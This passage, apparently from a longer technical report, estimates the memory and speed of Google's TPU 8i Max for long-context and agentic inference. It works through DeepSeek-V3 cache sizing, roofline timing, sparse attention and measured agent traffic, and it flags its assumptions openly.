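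If a data centre can't supply the extra flow, the water warms by 20°C instead, and the last chips on the line run about 10°C hotter, which would shorten their lives. ServeTheHome reports that Google gave a rule of thumb in its Hot Chips talk: chip wear roughly doubles with every 10 to 15°C rise. Customers who plan to install TPU 8i Max in their own buildings will need the required flow and water temperature from Google, as well as the wattage.

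### The host processor

Each TPU depends on a host, an ordinary processor that receives users' requests, cuts text into tokens, groups requests and starts work on the TPU. For agents, the host may also run the program that calls tools and decides what to send to the model next. TPU 8i's host is Google's own Axion processor, which uses the Arm instruction set. Earlier TPUs had x86 hosts, the type that Intel and AMD make.

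Google hasn't named the host processor for TPU 8i Max. LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises* (2026) says in its summary that both November systems contain x86 cores and suit private data centres better than the cloud. Tom's Hardware reports that TPU 8tx uses a fifth-generation AMD EPYC, which is an x86 processor, but lists the host of TPU 8i Max as "Not stated". Dotson also mentions AMD processors only for TPU 8tx, so LeMagIT may have applied a fact about TPU 8tx to both systems.

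Axion is the more likely host, because TPU 8i Max reuses TPU 8i's chips and Google already builds servers that combine those chips with Axion. An x86 version is still plausible, because many customers who install TPUs in their own data centres probably have years of software for x86. Python programs usually move to Arm with little trouble, but compiled libraries, security agents and monitoring tools need Arm versions.

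Google also has not disclosed how the host connects to the TPU. xpu.pub takes this as a sign that Google still uses PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards, rather than a faster link of its own. Ironwood uses PCIe, and Google's diagram of it shows a 16-lane PCIe 5 link. Such a link carries about 63 GB/s in each direction, less than 1% of Ironwood's HBM bandwidth. If TPU 8i Max uses the same kind of link, moving a 100 GB KV cache from the host's memory back to the package over a single link would take at least 1.6 seconds.

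## Estimating the memory a long-context workload needs

A KV cache has to move to the host's slower memory only if HBM is too small to hold it. To find out whether that will happen, a buyer can add up three amounts:

memory needed = weights + (cache per token × tokens held) + working space

All users share one copy of the weights, so the weights take a fixed amount of memory. "Tokens held" means the input and output tokens of every request in progress. Text that several requests share counts once if the software stores it once. Working space covers temporary results, communication buffers and memory lost to imperfect packing.

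The first two amounts can be calculated from a model's dimensions. Google doesn't publish these for Gemini, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published them for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model whose weights anyone can download. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters (another word for weights) and 61 layers. DeepSeek-V3 is no longer a leading model, but the method is the same for newer ones.

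### Weights

Storing 671 billion weights takes about 336 GB at 4 bits each, 671 GB at 8 bits, and about 1,342 GB at 16 bits. The 16-bit result matches the figure of over 1.34 TB in *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system for inference. Each token uses only 37 billion of the weights, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory capacity needed, because the next token may use different weights.

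The 4-bit figure is slightly too low in practice because it leaves out scale factors. If every block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale factor, these add 21 GB, for a total of about 356 GB. DeepSeek trained the model mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, so a 4-bit version has to be converted from the original, and a buyer would have to check that its answers are still good enough.

One TPU 8i has 288 GB of HBM, which is too little for the 4-bit weights even with no cache. If one TPU 8i Max has the 576 GB inferred from its bandwidth, it can hold the weights and leave about 240 GB for everything else.

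### The KV cache formula

In ordinary attention, each layer stores a key and a value for every attention head, so the size of the cache is

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Many models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one key and one value. For these models, "heads" in the formula means only the key-value heads. Counting the query heads instead is an easy mistake that greatly overestimates the memory needed. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) works this out for Meta's Llama-3-70B, which has 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads. For 128,000 tokens, the formula gives the correct 42 GB with the 8 key-value heads, but 336 GB with the 64 query heads.

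DeepSeek-V3 uses a third method, multi-head latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form. Inside the model, each token is a list of 7,168 numbers. A learned matrix shrinks this list to 512 numbers, which go into the cache, and other matrices can later expand them into keys and values for all 128 heads. The cache also holds 64 numbers that carry the token's position, which all heads share. That makes 576 numbers per token in each layer, and the formula becomes

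cache in bytes = layers × 576 × bytes per number × tokens

The keys and values come from the same 512 numbers, so we don't count them separately. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, one token takes 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives the same figure. A million tokens therefore take about 70 GB.

The table compares the three methods for a model with DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers and 128 numbers per head. Only the last row describes DeepSeek-V3 itself.

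| Attention method | Numbers per token per layer | Cache per token, 16-bit | Cache per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 128 heads | 32,768 | 4.0 MB | about 4,000 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 key-value heads | 2,048 | 250 KB | about 250 GB |
| Compressed | 576 | 70 KB | about 70 GB |

A model's size is a poor guide to the memory it needs for long contexts. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses grouped-query attention, stores 516 KB of key-value cache per token according to Zhao and colleagues, more than seven times as much as DeepSeek-V3. With 4-bit weights and a million tokens of context, it needs about 719 GB, of which 203 GB is weights and 516 GB is cache. DeepSeek-V3 has two-thirds more parameters but needs only 406 GB, with 336 GB for weights and 70 GB for cache.

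Dotson says a million tokens is the standard window for flagship models, but DeepSeek trained V3 only for windows of up to 128,000 tokens. The million-token examples below are therefore hypothetical for V3. The arithmetic still holds because the cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

### Working space

Working space is the hardest part to estimate because it depends on the software. Some of it is small. For example, if the hardware processes the input in pieces of 8,192 tokens, one set of intermediate results has 8,192 × 7,168 numbers, or 117 MB at 16 bits.

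Memory use can be far higher if the software expands the compressed cache into full keys and values for a million tokens at once. A single layer would then temporarily need about 66 GB, nearly as much as the whole compressed cache. Good software expands a few thousand tokens at a time, or rearranges the matrix multiplications to work directly on the compressed numbers.

Software also wastes memory when it reserves space for the longest context a request might reach. Singh (2026) reports in the survey *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that this wastes 60 to 80% of cache memory in practice. Paging reduces measured waste to below 4% by allocating memory in small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, as the context grows. vLLM, one of the serving programs that Google Cloud supports on TPUs, uses paging.

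The estimates below assume paging and reserve 10% of HBM for working space. The 10% is an assumption that a buyer should replace with a measurement.

### One model on one package

A TPU 8i Max has 576 GB of memory, or about 518 GB after setting aside 10%. The 4-bit weights take 336 GB, and the remaining 183 GB holds about 2.6 million tokens of cache, or 2.3 million if the weights need 356 GB. Either is enough for two users with million-token contexts.

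The result depends heavily on the HBM capacity, which is unconfirmed. Stacks of 24 GB would give a total of 384 GB, of which about 346 GB would be usable. The weights would leave only 10 GB of that, enough for about 144,000 tokens. If scale factors are included, the weights alone would exceed the usable memory.

The cache also has to fit into the separate memories on the package. If a TPU 8i Max appears to software as four devices, as Ironwood's design suggests, each has 144 GB. A quarter of the weights takes up 84 GB of that, which leaves 60 GB for the cache. Giving each device some of the attention heads works well for ordinary attention, but here every head uses the same compressed numbers, so each device would need a full copy of the 70 GB cache, which would not fit. The software has to divide the context by position instead, with 250,000 tokens on each device, and combine the four partial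 results in every layer.

Large deployments usually spread the weights over many more chips. DeepSeek reported that its smallest decode unit for V3 had 320 Nvidia GPUs, each holding one expert per layer. An expert is one of the blocks of weights that a mixture-of-experts model chooses between. The published dimensions imply that one expert from each of the 58 mixture-of-experts layers takes about 2.6 GB in total at 8 bits. Each GPU has 80 GB, so most of its memory is free for other uses. *FengHuang* describes the same strategy in SGLang, another serving program, which keeps the weights' share of memory small to leave room for caches.

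Spreading the weights across many chips lets each chip hold many more contexts. In one Boardfly group of 32 TPU 8i chips, each chip would hold 10.5 GB of weights and have room for about 3.5 million tokens of cache. On a single TPU 8i Max, the weights take up almost two-thirds of the usable memory, which leaves room for only 1.3 million tokens per chip. Someone who serves many users should therefore estimate memory for the whole deployment. The capacity of one package matters mainly for small installations and for models that leave plenty of its memory free.

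### Thirty agents and one codebase

Suppose a company runs 30 coding agents on DeepSeek-V3. Each has a million tokens of context, of which 900,000 are the company's codebase and 100,000 are the agent's own instructions, notes and test results.

If the software stores a separate cache for each agent, it holds 30 million tokens, which take about 2,100 GB at 16 bits. If it stores the codebase once, it holds 900,000 + 30 × 100,000 = 3.9 million tokens, which take 274 GB. The shared codebase accounts for 63 GB of that and the agents' private text for 211 GB. Cutting 10,000 tokens from every agent's notes would therefore save 21 GB, compared with 0.7 GB for cutting 10,000 tokens from the codebase.

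An 8-bit cache halves all these figures. The table adds 336 GB of weights in each case and again sets aside 10% of HBM. It assumes the chips share one copy of the weights and that the software can divide the caches evenly.

| Cache | Cache size | Cache and weights | TPU 8i chips | TPU 8i Max packages, at 576 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, separate copies | 2,108 GB | 2,444 GB | 10 | 5 |
| 16-bit, codebase stored once | 274 GB | 610 GB | 3 | 2 |
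| 8-bit, separate copies | 1,054 GB | 1,390 GB | 6 | 3 |
| 8-bit, codebase stored once | 137 GB | 473 GB | 2 | 1 |

Sharing alone isn't enough to fit the workload on one TPU 8i Max, because 610 GB exceeds even the full 576 GB. With both sharing and an 8-bit cache, it fits on one package with about 46 GB to spare. A more cautious estimate leaves less than 10 GB free. It assumes the software keeps the 64 position numbers at 16 bits to protect accuracy, which increases the cache to 152 GB. It also includes scale factors, which increase the weights to 356 GB and bring the total to about 509 GB. If the package turns out to have 384 GB, the company needs two packages.

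The 8-bit cache may also affect answer quality. Singh finds that simple methods lose quality faster below 4 bits, which suggests that 8 bits is fairly safe. But DeepSeek-V3's cache is already compressed, so it may have less redundancy to lose than an ordinary cache. The company should compare the agents' work with both formats before it relies on the memory saving.

Storing the codebase once does not change the answers, but the simplest way to share it, prefix caching, requires every agent's context to begin with exactly the same codebase tokens. This is because, beyond the first layer, the cached numbers for a token depend on all the tokens before it. If each context starts with the agent's name or the current time, the caches differ from there on and no memory is saved.

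Edits can break the sharing too. If one agent changes a file 400,000 tokens into the codebase and the software updates the text in place, the 500,000 shared tokens after that point no longer match. The agent then needs a private cache for them, which takes another 35 GB at 16 bits. Leaving the original text alone and adding the edit at the end of the agent's context takes less memory, because only the edit needs new cache. The codebase at the start gradually goes out of date, so the company has to rebuild the shared cache from time to time. During a rebuild, the old and new copies may both be in memory, and the second copy takes another 63 GB at 16 bits or 32 GB at 8 bits, which the cautious version of the one-package plan has no room for.

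### Google's claim about caches on silicon

When Google introduced TPU 8i in April, *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) described it as "hosting massive KV Caches entirely on silicon". The same sentence mentions both the 384 MB of SRAM and the 288 GB of HBM. If "on silicon" includes HBM, which is also made of silicon, the claim is true but would apply to any accelerator with a lot of HBM. Gupta and Mugazambi make the milder and more specific claim that the larger SRAM lets TPU 8i keep "a larger KV Cache" on the silicon.

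At 70,272 bytes per token, the 384 MB of SRAM on one TPU 8i holds about 5,500 tokens of DeepSeek-V3's cache. The 768 MB on a TPU 8i Max holds about 11,000, or roughly 16 pages of text, and an 8-bit cache doubles that to 22,000. These are upper limits, since SRAM also has to hold the weights and intermediate results in use. A short chat with one user could fit, but a million-token context could not. Keeping 11,000 of its tokens in SRAM permanently would avoid only about 1% of the cache reads from HBM.

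The model works through its layers one at a time, so it needs only one layer's cache at any moment. For a million tokens, one layer's cache takes 1.15 GB at 16 bits, which is more than a TPU 8i Max's SRAM can hold. At 8 bits it takes 576 MB and would fit if the software could divide it among the package's separate SRAM pools. Each layer's cache would then have to replace the previous layer's, so the whole cache would pass through SRAM once for each token.

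On one package, SRAM is therefore a staging area for a million-token context. The chip copies a block of the cache from HBM into SRAM, uses it for all 128 heads, and fetches the next block while it calculates. More SRAM allows larger blocks and makes it easier to keep the arithmetic units supplied with data, but the chip still has to read the cache from HBM for every token of the answer.

The claim is more plausible for a whole pod, because the chips can split a cache between them. The 1,024 active chips in a TPU 8i pod have 393 GB of SRAM in total, enough for about 5.6 million tokens of DeepSeek-V3's cache. The 30 agents' 274 GB of cache would fit in the SRAM of 714 chips, with the weights in HBM. Vahdat writes that Google sized the SRAM for the caches of reasoning models "at production scale", which suggests Google was thinking of large deployments like this.

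Storing a single million-token cache in SRAM would take 183 chips. Those chips would be spread over at least six Boardfly groups and would have to combine partial results across the network in each of the 61 layers for every token. The pod's SRAM has room for five such caches, while its HBM has room for about 3,800. The lawyer's 200,000-token contract would take 37 chips, slightly more than one group. Keeping caches in SRAM makes more sense for short contexts that need very fast answers.

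On TPU 8i Max, a million-token cache would fill the SRAM of 92 packages. A pod with 1,024 active packages could hold about 11 million tokens in SRAM. If the pod were limited to 1,024 active chips instead, it would hold no more than a TPU 8i pod.

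## Estimating speed: reading the context and producing the answer

Once a model and its caches fit in memory, speed depends on how fast the chip can read them and how fast it can calculate. The roofline method turns these two figures into a quick estimate. In each step a chip moves a certain number of bytes and performs a certain number of operations. If it can do both at the same time, then

minimum time = the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ peak compute)

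The name comes from a graph of speed against operations per byte, which rises while bandwidth is the limit and flattens at peak compute, like the outline of a roof. Real systems also lose time that they can't overlap with other work. *Efficient LLM Inference*, a modelling study from Nvidia (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), adds a separate term for this time, most of which chips spend waiting for each other's results.

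The estimates below use the derived figures for TPU 8i Max, 20.2 FP4 PFLOPS and 17.2 TB/s. All times are minimums and all speeds are maximums.

### One token of the answer

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, which take up 18.5 GB at 4 bits each. Its cache for a million tokens takes up 70.3 GB at 16 bits per value. With full attention, the chip reads these weights and the entire cache for every token of the answer, a total of about 89 GB.

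At TPU 8i's bandwidth, reading 89 GB takes 10.3 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 97 tokens a second. This figure is only for comparing bandwidth, because the model doesn't fit on one TPU 8i. At TPU 8i Max's bandwidth, the same read takes 5.2 milliseconds, for at most 194 tokens a second. Producing each token also takes about 17 trillion operations, nearly all of them for attention. At the FP4 peak these take 0.8 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

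The lawyer's 200,000-token contract has a much smaller cache of 14 GB. Each step reads 33 GB and takes 1.9 milliseconds, so a 500-token answer could appear in about a second.

These figures assume that the software reads only the experts each token needs. Davies and colleagues instead count all of DeepSeek-V3's weights in every step, because they assume that chips load experts early to hide the delay. At 4 bits, that would raise the total for a million-token context to 406 GB and the time to 23.6 milliseconds. For a single user, the way the software loads experts can therefore matter more than the second chip.

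### Serving several users at once

Grouping users lets them share each read of the weights, but small groups save less when the model is a mixture of experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, most of that model's layers have 256 experts and use eight of them per token, plus one that every token shares. Two users' tokens will mostly need different experts, so the chip has to read nearly twice as many expert weights as for one user.

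The table gives the data read per token produced and the time one TPU 8i Max takes to read it, assuming each token's experts are chosen at random. A step for eight users takes eight times as long as shown but produces eight tokens.

| Users per step | Weights read per token | Total, million-token contexts | Total, 10,000-token contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5 GB | 88.8 GB, 5.2 ms | 19.2 GB, 1.1 ms |
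| 2 | 14.2 GB | 84.5 GB, 4.9 ms | 14.9 GB, 0.9 ms |
| 8 | 10.2 GB | 80.5 GB, 4.7 ms | 10.9 GB, 0.6 ms |
| 32 | 6.8 GB | 77.1 GB, 4.5 ms | 7.5 GB, 0.4 ms |
| 256 | 1.3 GB | 71.6 GB, 4.2 ms | 2.0 GB, 0.1 ms |

With 10,000-token contexts, serving 256 users together cuts the data read per token by a factor of more than nine. With million-token contexts, the reduction is only 19%, because each user's private cache still adds 70.3 GB. The caches of 256 such users would also need about 36 packages. One package has room for two of these users, and serving both raises its total output from 194 to 204 tokens a second but cuts each user's speed by almost half.

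ServeTheHome reports from Google's Hot Chips talk that the cost of inference rises quickly as operators reduce the delay for each user. This is usually because fast answers require serving users in small groups, so fewer people share each read of the weights. That reason mostly doesn't apply to users with private million-token contexts, so an operator saves little by making them wait.

### When attention runs short of arithmetic

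Speed estimates for attention over a 16-bit cache should use the 16-bit peak, not the FP4 peak. If 16-bit arithmetic runs at half the estimated 8-bit speed, its peak is about 2.5 PFLOPS on TPU 8i and 5 PFLOPS on TPU 8i Max. This is plausible because *Ragged Paged Attention* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 2.3 PFLOPS for Ironwood.

In each layer, DeepSeek-V3's 128 attention heads all use the same 576 cached numbers per token, which take up 1,152 bytes. For each cached token, a head does 576 multiplications and 576 additions to compare its query with the key, and another 512 of each to mix in the value. Together, the 128 heads do 278,528 operations per cached token, or about 242 for every byte read.

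At the assumed 16-bit speed, TPU 8i Max can perform 294 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Attention therefore uses 82% of the available arithmetic, and memory bandwidth is still the limit. Llama-style models with grouped-query attention need far fewer operations per byte, because only a few heads share each key and value.

Any technique that gets more use out of each cache read can push DeepSeek-V3 over the limit. If the system drafts one token ahead and checks two tokens in a single step, one read of the cache serves both, which raises the work to 484 operations per byte. Even if every draft is correct, attention then takes 18% less time per token instead of 50%.

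Arithmetic also limits the 30 coding agents that share a codebase. With a 16-bit cache and one stored copy of the codebase, they fit on two TPU 8i Max packages. If the software reads the codebase separately for each agent, a step takes at least 67 milliseconds. If it reads the codebase once for all 30, the memory reads take only 14 milliseconds, but the attention arithmetic takes 50, so each agent gets at most about 20 tokens a second. Only faster arithmetic would raise that rate. Doing the attention in 8-bit numbers could halve the 50 milliseconds.

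### Reading a million tokens

Prefill needs two operations per weight for each token. For DeepSeek-V3 and a million tokens, that comes to 2 × 37 billion × 1 million, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations. At 20.2 PFLOPS, this would take under four seconds.

Attention takes much longer. Each token attends to all the tokens before it, which makes about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of tokens. During prefill, software can expand the compressed cache into full keys of 192 numbers and values of 128 numbers for each head. Each pair then takes 640 operations per head, and 128 heads in each of 61 layers bring the total to 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. At peak speed, the whole prefill takes at least 127 seconds on TPU 8i Max and at least 255 seconds on TPU 8i.

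Working directly on the compressed numbers would avoid the expansion but take 3.4 times as many attention operations. This is a good choice in decode, where it reduces memory traffic, but a poor one in prefill.

The number of attention operations grows with the square of the context length. At about 30,000 tokens, attention takes as many operations as the weights do. At a million tokens, it accounts for 97% of the operations. The lawyer's contract is a fifth as long as the million-token context but takes less than a twentieth of the time, 5.7 seconds.

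Memory bandwidth hardly affects prefill. If the software processes the input in pieces of 8,192 tokens and rereads all the weights for each piece, those reads take about 2.4 seconds in total, and the chip can do them while it calculates.

### How far real runs fall short

The closest useful measurements come from Ironwood. Jiang and colleagues, who work at Google, tested the attention software that vLLM and SGLang use on TPUs. They used the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 16-bit numbers and contexts of up to 32,768 tokens. They ran decode on 128 requests together and prefill on a single request. The prefill results below are for causal attention, in which a token can attend only to earlier tokens, as in DeepSeek-V3.

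| Context length | Decode, share of peak memory bandwidth | Prefill, share of usable compute | Prefill, share of full 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 24% | 17% | 8% |
| 8,192 tokens | 84% | 58% | 29% |
| 32,768 tokens | 86% | 63% | 31% |

The decode result is very good for long contexts and may be an underestimate. The paper counts data reads in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than the decimal gigabytes chip makers normally use for bandwidth. If Ironwood's peak bandwidth is in decimal gigabytes, the true share of that peak at 32,768 tokens is about 92%.

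Prefill falls much further short of the peak, partly because Llama 3 8B's attention heads are too small to fill the hardware. Ironwood's systolic arrays are 256 by 256 numbers, but each head has only 128 numbers, so half of each array does no useful work. The "usable compute" column already includes this reduction. With heads of 256 numbers, Jiang and colleagues reached 56% of the full peak.

DeepSeek-V3's keys of 192 numbers would fill three-quarters of such an array and its values of 128 numbers would fill half, so attention could reach at most 62.5% of the peak overall. If TPU 8i has arrays of the same size, prefill would take much longer than two minutes. Each row of the next table adds one assumption to those above it.

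| Assumption | Million-token prefill on one TPU 8i Max |
|---|---|
| All arithmetic at the FP4 peak | 2.1 minutes |
| Attention at the assumed 16-bit peak | 8.3 minutes |
| Arrays only partly full | 13 minutes |
| 63% of the usable compute, as on Ironwood | 21 minutes |

Computing attention with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the last three results. Operators can also spread prefill over many chips, as DeepSeek does for V3 on units of 32 Nvidia GPUs. Thirty-two TPU 8i Max packages could cut the time from 21 minutes to about 40 seconds if they divided the work perfectly. With only one package, a company that expects to load a new million-token codebase in two minutes could wait ten times as long.

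At 86% of the bandwidth, decode would take 6.0 milliseconds instead of 5.2. Even this may be optimistic, because the roofline method can badly underestimate the time for arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues ran their decode test at 32,768 tokens with memory transfers switched off, and it still took 1.9 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 for the complete operation. Based on Llama 3 8B's operation count, the arithmetic should have taken about 1% as long as the memory reads. Part of the difference arose because there were too few queries to fill the arrays, and part came from work outside the arrays, such as unpacking keys and values.

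DeepSeek-V3 should show a smaller gap, since its 128 heads supply more queries for each cached token. But it leaves little arithmetic capacity unused. If its attention reached 63% of the assumed 16-bit peak, the arithmetic would take 5.3 milliseconds, longer than the 4.1 milliseconds it takes to read the cache. Reading the weights adds 1.1 milliseconds, for a total of 6.4 milliseconds, or about 156 tokens a second instead of 194.

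These measurements cover only attention on a single chip. A complete service also has to run the other layers, schedule requests and wait for the network. Software can change the service's speed more than a new chip does. Jiang and colleagues report that token throughput in vLLM on TPUs has risen two- to fivefold since vLLM adopted their attention software in February 2025.

### How sparse attention changes the estimate

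All the estimates so far assume full attention. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a newer family of models, built for million-token contexts, that avoids most of the work full attention requires. Some layers merge the cache entries of every few tokens into one, then use a small scoring component, the indexer, to select which merged entries each token attends to. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to all the merged entries.

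At a million tokens, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needs, even though V3.2 already used sparse attention. DeepSeek puts the cache at about 2% of what grouped-query attention with eight key-value heads would need. For a model with 61 layers, 2% is about 5 GB per million tokens, compared with 70 GB for V3.

V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token, or 24.5 GB if each takes 4 bits. One TPU 8i Max has the bandwidth to read these weights and the whole 5 GB cache in 1.7 milliseconds, though the complete model has 1.6 trillion weights and needs more than one package. The weights now make up most of the data, so grouping users is worthwhile again, even at a million tokens.

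Prefill changes even more. As an example, suppose a model like V3 keeps one entry for every four tokens and each token attends to 2,048 of them. Its indexer has 64 heads of 128 numbers. Reading a million tokens then takes:

- 7.4 × 10¹⁶ operations for the weights;
- 3.5 × 10¹⁶ for attention to the selected entries;
- 12.5 × 10¹⁶ for the indexer, which still has to score every earlier entry.

The total is about 12 seconds at the FP4 peak, compared with 127 seconds for full attention. Choosing which entries to attend to is now the largest part of the work. Real runs will again take longer, partly because the selected entries are scattered in memory.

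*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model that uses a later version of compressed sparse attention in all but two layers. A buyer who estimates the prefill hardware for such a model from its context length alone, as if it used full attention, could overestimate it by a factor of ten.

### One TPU 8i Max or two TPU 8i chips

The roofline method gives the same estimates for one TPU 8i Max as for two TPU 8i chips in separate packages. In the full-attention example, these are 5.2 milliseconds per token and 127 seconds for prefill. Only the link between the chips can make one setup faster than the other.

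If the software splits every layer of DeepSeek-V3 across the two chips, with two collectives per layer, each token needs 122 collectives. At an assumed 1 microsecond each, they take 0.12 milliseconds in total. Even if moving the chips into one package eliminated this time, the step would be only 2.3% shorter. Davies and colleagues assume three collectives per layer, which would raise the reduction to 3.4%.

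As with the CAE, the saving is larger for short contexts. With 10,000 tokens, reading the weights and cache takes 1.1 milliseconds, and removing 0.12 milliseconds of communication would shorten the step by about 10%.

Prefill sends far more data between the chips. Combining partial results for a million tokens sends 14.3 GB in each direction per collective, or 1.75 TB for all 122. A single ICI link, which carries about 200 GB/s each way, would need almost nine seconds. The chips can do most of that transfer during the two minutes of full-attention arithmetic. With sparse attention, the arithmetic may take only 12 seconds, so a faster link becomes more useful.

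Communication also takes a larger share of the time as the number of packages grows. Suppose 32 TPU 8i Max packages work on one user's million-token context. Each reads 1/32 of the data, which takes 0.16 milliseconds. Davies and colleagues assume 1.5 microseconds per collective for systems of more than 16 chips, and another 0.8 microseconds per layer to send tokens to their experts. These delays add 0.32 milliseconds, twice as long as the memory reads take. The step therefore takes 0.48 milliseconds, so 32 packages are only about 11 times as fast as one. The CAE, which shortens collectives, and Boardfly, which shortens routes across the pod, should help most at this scale.

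Expert routing also makes work uneven, because some experts receive more tokens than others. A layer can't finish until its busiest expert has. In simulations by Davies and colleagues, the busiest DeepSeek-V3 expert received three times the average number of tokens when 64 users shared a step. Their model suggests this adds little time overall, because decode leaves some arithmetic capacity unused. The DeepSeek-V3 report describes keeping extra copies of the most popular experts to even out the load.

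With enough users, a system can hide much of the time spent on expert traffic by computing while the data is sent. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that overlapping the two in small portions made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast on Nvidia and Huawei hardware. For V4-Pro, according to the paper, communication stays hidden as long as the chip performs no more than 6,144 operations for every byte its network can carry.

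DeepSeek notes that current hardware runs V4's mixture of 4-bit weights and 8-bit data at 8-bit speed, which would be about 10 PFLOPS on TPU 8i Max. By the rule, the package needs about 1,640 GB/s of network bandwidth in each direction. If 19.2 Tb/s counts both directions, one TPU 8i has 1,200 GB/s each way. A TPU 8i Max that keeps both chips' external links would have 2,400 GB/s, which is enough. With only one chip's links, it would have about a quarter less bandwidth than it needs and would run large expert models more slowly than two separate TPU 8i chips.

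## Deciding which workloads suit it

In its announcement, quoted by Tom's Hardware, Google mentions dozens of agents working together. *Google launches TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max for artificial intelligence* (Walker, 2026) lists agents that analyse large codebases or long videos. Kitson names software engineering, mathematics and pharmaceutical research. These jobs put very different demands on the hardware, and some gain little from a bigger package.

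### What fills the context in each use

A coding agent's context holds source files, instructions, test results and its own earlier attempts. Agents on the same project can share the source files, as the 30 agents in the memory example do. The model first processes those files during prefill. After that, decode takes most of the model's time if the system keeps the cache.

Teams of agents don't necessarily need long contexts. Vahdat and Lohmeyer describe a main agent that divides a goal into tasks for a fleet of specialised agents, each of which may need only a small part of the material. Thirty agents with 30,000 tokens each hold 900,000 tokens, fewer than one agent with a full million-token window. Google also designed the ordinary TPU 8i for agents.

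Video workloads benefit much more from TPU 8i Max's extra compute than from its extra bandwidth, because they spend most of their time in prefill. Suppose a model turns each second of video into 300 tokens, so that an hour takes 1.08 million. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, reading a million tokens takes at least 127 seconds on one TPU 8i Max, while generating a 500-token answer takes at least 2.6 seconds. A user would have to ask roughly 50 questions about the same video before decode took as long as prefill. Users can share the cache only if they ask about the same video.

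A mathematics problem may be short, but the model can write hundreds of thousands of tokens of attempts, checks and corrections, which fill the context. If DeepSeek-V3 writes 200,000 tokens on one TPU 8i Max, decode takes at least five minutes, while prefill of a 5,000-token problem takes a fraction of a second. Parallel attempts at one problem share only the problem statement and any reference material.

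Pharmaceutical research is too broad to classify as one workload. An agent that reads trial reports and papers starts with a long prefill, and colleagues can share the cached documents. A model that predicts the shapes of molecules may have no KV cache, in which case a chip designed for long contexts doesn't suit it.

### What real agent traffic looks like

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Each developer request led to about nine model calls on average. The median call had 119,000 tokens of cached history, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens. Across the dataset, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache.

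For a call of that size, keeping the cache matters more than doubling the hardware, which can at best halve the call's time. With DeepSeek-V3 on one TPU 8i Max, the roofline minimum is about 0.03 seconds to read the new tokens and 0.33 seconds to write the output. If the system has discarded the cache, it has to process all 120,000 tokens again, which takes at least 2.2 seconds and makes the call about seven times as long.

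Most cache misses in *TraceLab* came after the developer had stopped to read, think or type. Using the same data, *TokTier* (2026) calculates that the cached share of a call averaged 96% after a pause of less than a minute, 70% after 5 to 15 minutes and 17% after more than an hour. Misses made providers reprocess 3.8 tokens for every token of new input. Tool calls were usually short, but the 4% that ran longer than a minute accounted for 85% of tool time.

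The developers in *TraceLab* mostly used agents for research on computer systems, so their habits may be unusual. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much larger dataset from Microsoft, with more than 121 million model calls from four workplace applications.

| Application | Sessions | Median calls per session | Input tokens from cache |
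|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 691,293 | 13 | 80% |
| Enterprise Assistant | 23,538 | 1 | 51% |
| Coding Agent | 8,157 | 14 (events, including tool runs) | 50% |
| Enterprise Chat | 13.2 million | 3 | 27% |

In Deep Research, the software started 89% of the calls without a new message from the user. The median context grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the 30th call. These contexts are long by chat standards but far short of a million tokens, and most would fit comfortably in the 128,000-token window of a smaller model.

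The caches are also idle most of the time. The median pause between calls was 6 to 10 seconds, but some pauses were far longer, and Deep Research's models were working for only 5.6% of the time its caches would have to stay in memory. An idle cache takes up HBM capacity without using any bandwidth or compute. Of the things TPU 8i Max could double, HBM capacity would therefore help this kind of traffic most, but Google hasn't stated how much HBM it has.

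Microsoft's models are confidential, so Arya and colleagues estimated memory from the published dimensions of Llama-2-70B, which needs 328 KB of cache per token. At the peak, keeping every live Deep Research session at its largest size would take 502 TB. A pod of 1,024 TPU 8i Max packages would have about 590 TB, if each package has 576 GB. With DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache, the same sessions would need 108 TB, so the choice of model affects the hardware bill more than the choice between TPU 8i and TPU 8i Max.

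### Whether models use a long context well

Microsoft's traces and the public version of *TraceLab* contain no text, so they show how many tokens the models received but not whether the models used them well.

Attention has a built-in difficulty with long inputs. It turns each match between a query and a key into a weight using an exponential function, then scales the weights so that they add up to one. If one relevant token scores *s* points higher than *N* equally irrelevant tokens, its weight is

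e^s ÷ (e^s + N)

If the relevant token's attention score is 9.2 points higher than the others, it gets half of the total weight among 10,000 other tokens, but only 1% among a million. To get half among a million, it needs a lead of 13.8 points. Models can learn to produce larger leads, and they have many attention heads that can respond to different things, so a long context makes the relevant token harder to pick out but not impossible.

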